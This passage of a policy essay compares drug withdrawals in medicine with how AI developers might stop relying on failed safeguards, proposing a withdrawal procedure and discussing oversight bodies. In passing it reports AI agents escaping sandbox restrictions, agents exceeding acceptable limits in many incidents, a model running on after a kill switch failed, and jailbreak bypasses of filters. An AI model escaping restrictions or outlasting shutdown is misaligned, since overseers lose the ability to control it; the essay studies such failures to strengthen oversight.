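Gradual or partial failure fits more of the slow cases than any other explanation. SHA-1 weakened over fifteen years, and the signs of trouble with OpenAI's sandboxes looked like separate faults. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that medicines stay on sale after reports of harm partly because it is hard to establish that the medicine was the cause. Chain-of-thought monitoring is now weakening gradually too. However, Anthropic's tests also lost their value gradually, and the bypass of Fable 5 was only partial.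 People acted quickly in both cases because somebody treated the uncertainty as reason enough to act. Gradual failure therefore seems to cause delay mainly when nobody has agreed in advance how much failure is too much.

Having something to lose by admitting failure is a plausible reason for slow withdrawal in almost every case, but its effect is hard to isolate in any of them. Covis was defending a product it had bought, whereas OpenAI's text classifier was free and easy to give up. But cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably expensive, and OpenAI did it anyway. Mowshowitz notes that Sam Altman described that decision as part of the normal course of business. A company may find it easier to admit a failure if withdrawals are routine.

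### How contradicted claims survive in medicine

Researchers also keep defending claims that earn them no money. *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis, 2007) started with two observational studies from 1993 that had linked vitamin E supplements to roughly 40% less heart disease. In 2000 a large randomised trial called HOPE found no benefit. The paper sampled articles that cited the 1993 studies before and after HOPE, and two investigators independently judged whether each article favoured vitamin E. The paper then examined articles from 2006 that cited two other contradicted claims.

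| Claim | Main contradicting trials | Year of citing articles | Articles judged | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin E prevents heart disease | 2000 | 1997 | 53 | 77% |
| | | 2001 | 56 | 57% |
| | | 2005 | 56 | 50% |
| Beta-carotene prevents cancer | 1994–1996 | 2006 | 16 | 62.5% |
| Oestrogen prevents dementia | 2004 | 2006 | 47 | 61.7% |

Many of the favourable articles ignored the contrary evidence. Of the 60 articles from 2001 and 2005 that favoured vitamin E, only 10 cited HOPE. None of the 10 that favoured beta-carotene cited the most prominent trial against it, although that trial was twelve years old. Writers who did address the evidence objected to the dose, the form of the vitamin, the patients' diet or the length of the trials. Some of these objections may be valid, but Tatsioni and colleagues found nearly every possible kind of objection and considered this consistent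 with "a belief that is defended at all cost". Covis similarly argued that PROLONG had tested Makena on the wrong women.

These percentages overstate how much support the claims had across medicine, because people who cite a study are often those who find it useful. The 1993 studies were also being cited less. By 2006 their yearly citations had fallen to 20% of the peak, compared with 55% for all articles that the same journal published in 1993. Writers who cited HOPE may already have been sceptical, so having everyone read it might have changed fewer minds than the figures suggest. Still, someone who reads only the original paper on defensive distillation is as badly informed as someone who read only the early work on beta-carotene.

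Trials often contradict established medical practices. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) examined 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices, published between 2003 and 2017. Of these, 1,644 tested practices already in use rather than new ones. In 415 of the 1,644, the practice did no better than an older or lesser form of care. The researchers excluded 19 whose findings were contradicted by systematic reviews and called the remaining 396 "medical reversals", which make up 13% of all the trials and 24% of the trials of established practices.

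This does not mean that a quarter of medicine is useless, because researchers may be more likely to test practices they already doubt, and the count relies on how each trial's investigators interpreted their own results. For nearly half of the reversals, systematic reviews were inconclusive or did not exist. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also did not measure how long doctors kept using the practices. They write that doctors abandon them slowly and with resistance, but base this on earlier work, including that of Tatsioni and colleagues.

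Trust in a practice can also discourage people from testing it. *Getting It Right*, an article on clinical trials, describes the American trial of combined hormone replacement therapy after menopause. Critics called the trial a waste of money or even unethical, because half the women would miss out on the treatment's "known benefits". In July 2002 the National Institutes of Health halted the trial because women on the treatment appeared to have a higher risk of breast cancer, heart disease and stroke.

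### Reasons for caution, and the cost of waiting

A leaky filter is often worth keeping until a better one is ready, but the developer can stop counting on it in the safety case the day the leak is found.

Early warnings are also often wrong, or at least never confirmed. *Epidemiology beyond its limits* revisits 53 suspected links between exposures and diseases that appeared in a sceptical 1995 magazine article. About a quarter of those the article presented as doubtful are now widely accepted as causal, including tanning devices as a cause of melanoma and radon in homes as a cause of lung cancer. Ignoring every doubtful link would have left these causes of cancer in place, though acting on all of them would have caused many false alarms. Even a sound negative trial can mislead. A correspondent quoted in the blog post *how to think about medical reversals* (2019) points out that patients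 vary and trials focus on averages, so a trial can miss a large benefit to a few people.

Secrecy is partly justified in AI, because attackers can learn from a public notice which filter is broken. A developer can reasonably withhold the details of a jailbreak while it repairs the filter. It can still warn other companies that use the same design and announce that the filter has failed without explaining how.

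Anthropic's warning that a low threshold for recalls would essentially halt new releases is harder to judge. In medicine, the power to withdraw products has not halted new releases. Onakpoya and colleagues cite figures showing that fewer than 2% of the new drugs the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011 were later withdrawn. But drugs go through long trials before approval, whereas researchers have found bypasses in nearly every AI safeguard they have studied closely. If one bypass were enough for a recall, few AI models would stay on sale. Demotion or a temporary restriction would be a more proportionate response to most failures.

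Waiting also harms people, often those who had no part in the decision. Hugging Face suffered a break-in about six weeks after OpenAI's staff first saw an agent escape its restrictions. In medicine, continued reliance also wastes money. Herrera-Perez and colleagues cite an estimate that Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, spent between $1.9 billion and $8.5 billion on 26 low-value services in 2008–2009.

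Long delays can be avoided. Onakpoya and colleagues found that from 1985 onwards, more than 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report of harm, compared with just over half for the whole period they studied. The formal decision on Makena took years, while the informal decision on GPT-4o took days. A developer could impose temporary limits at once and leave the formal decision for later, which would combine the speed of the GPT-4o decision with the public reasoning of the Makena one.

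### What a formal procedure would need

The cases support six elements. The table shows how a developer might fill them in for an invented filter against hacking requests.

| Element | Entry for the invented filter |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The filter misses more than 8% of fresh attacks in a weekly test |
| Named decider | The head of safety, or a deputy on call, can restrict the model alone |
| Status for each use | Not counted for models with strong hacking skills; one layer among several for weaker models |
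| Deadline | Restrict access within 24 hours; review the restriction every 7 days; decide within 30 |
| Notice | Owners of every safety case that cites the filter, and companies that license it |
| Reinstatement | Outside testers find a miss rate below 5%, using attacks devised after the repair |

A trigger matters most for gradual failures. NIST could act early because it knew how hard finding a SHA-1 collision should have been. OpenAI's staff had no comparably clear threshold for the sandbox. The trigger also has to be selective, because no company could stop work for every incident. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents went beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. Mowshowitz would count a model's attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This is sensible for a trigger, because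 repeated attempts reveal a problem before one succeeds.

One person should be able to stop something risky without first persuading everyone else, because an unnecessary pause is usually easier to undo than a break-in. Requiring several approvals makes sense for starting or restarting it. OpenAI's September guidelines for frontier training call for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that power isn't concentrated at one level of management.

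Giving a technique a separate status for each use avoids having to choose between keeping it for every use and withdrawing it from all of them. NIST did this with SHA-1, and the FDA has done it with drugs. In 2008 the FDA gave bevacizumab (Avastin) accelerated approval for breast cancer that had spread, but later evidence showed that the drug did not improve overall survival. Herrera-Perez and colleagues report that the agency withdrew its approval only for that use in November 2011.

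Deadlines would have helped most with Makena, where the FDA took nineteen months just to propose withdrawal. Onakpoya and colleagues recommend common guidelines for deciding when to withdraw a drug, and suggest temporary suspensions or restrictions when a serious reaction is suspected. Fable 5's nineteen days off the market show why a suspension needs review dates as well. A deadline for stopping a model also doesn't help if the shutdown mechanism fails. Fladgate reports that an automated kill switch failed on 20 September 2026, and the model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

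Notice that a technique has failed should reach people who already rely on it and appear wherever new readers will find the original claim. OpenAI's notice about its text classifier appeared with the original claim but did not reach existing users. Publishers could put a similar notice on papers about broken defences. The vitamin E articles suggest that this would help some readers, though others would look for reasons to dismiss the notice.

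Conditions for reinstatement protect both the party seeking it and the people who rely on the decision. Anthropic had no published standard to meet when it wanted Fable 5 back on the market, and manufacturers of repaired medical devices sometimes wait months for the FDA to close a recall. A developer that sets the conditions before a failure also has less room to lower them afterwards.

No case in the first table tests all six elements together, so the evidence for the combination is indirect.

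### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Attackers deliberately study AI safeguards and share what works. Drugs can also lose their effect, because germs and cancer cells evolve resistance or a patient's body becomes tolerant, but this isn't deliberate. A filter's miss rate can therefore rise overnight, whereas a drug's rate of side effects usually changes little unless doctors start giving it to different patients. Evidence that a repair worked also goes out of date much faster for AI safeguards, so a reinstated safeguard needs repeated tests, while a drug regulator might accept one good trial.

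AI models are also replaced much faster than drugs, so a proceeding as long as Makena's would outlast several generations of models. Developers often stop relying on a safeguard by replacing the model, without deciding whether the safeguard had failed. This can look like a fast withdrawal, but the weakness carries over if they use the same safeguard on the next model. A withdrawal procedure for AI should therefore track techniques separately from the models they protect.

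Exposure is easier to estimate in medicine, where researchers can often find out from prescriptions and medical records how many people took a drug. An AI developer has records of its own users but cannot count the harmful requests that its filter failed to recognise. For a published defence, nobody knows which companies use it. Ten known bypasses might have come from a hundred attempts or from a million, so the failure rate cannot be calculated from the bypasses alone.

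AI has the advantage over medicine in other ways. The PROLONG trial took nine years, while an AI developer can try thousands of attacks on a repaired filter within days. The developer can also switch off a model on its own servers without finding every customer. Long delays are therefore harder to excuse in AI than in medicine, at least for models that their developers host.

### Who could run the procedure

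A developer is best placed to impose the first limits because it sees the evidence first and controls the model. An outside body is better suited to keep a public list of failed techniques or decide whether a repair is good enough.

One candidate is a body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) compares it to the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

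SAFA's reported tasks cover parts of a withdrawal procedure. 李佳's Chinese news report *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* lists support for outside testing before release, rules for reporting safety incidents, standards for carrying out the companies' voluntary commitments, and a system for accrediting auditors. Incident reports could trigger the procedure, and accredited auditors could check repairs. The list does not include deciding when companies should stop relying on a technique, and the planners have not settled whether SAFA will test models itself.

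SAFA would have two weaknesses in this role. Its founders would help judge techniques they use in their own products, and its coverage would be incomplete. 李佳 reports that Meta and many open-model developers are not expected to be in the first round of assessments. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Some in the industry also fear that SAFA could become a barrier to competitors, especially those who publish their models.

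Competition law might limit how far the companies can cooperate. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules. A shared warning that a filter design has failed seems easier to defend than an agreement among rivals to delay their products, so SAFA might do better to start with warnings.

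CAISI, the US government centre that tested Fable 5's safeguards, would be more independent of the developers, but ETV Bharat reports concerns among industry insiders that it lacks the expertise and funding to examine the most complex systems. CAISI might not need power over every company. NIST's decisions on SHA-1 bound only federal agencies, and browser makers then did much to end its use on the web. Large customers and cloud providers could have a similar effect in AI by refusing to accept safety cases that rely on a failed technique.

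Only a government can compel a developer that refuses to cooperate. On 10 November 2026 Australia announced plans for a regulator that could enforce security controls, independent evaluation and rapid incident reporting, with significant penalties. Piper Alderman notes that the government has not published draft legislation, a starting date or the thresholds for which companies the rules will cover. The announcement also includes no limits on how the government may use incident reports, although a government review recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents and near misses. Without such protections, companies would have another reason to keep quiet about a failing safeguard.

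BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed an international agreement called the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies promise to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not signed, and it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises.
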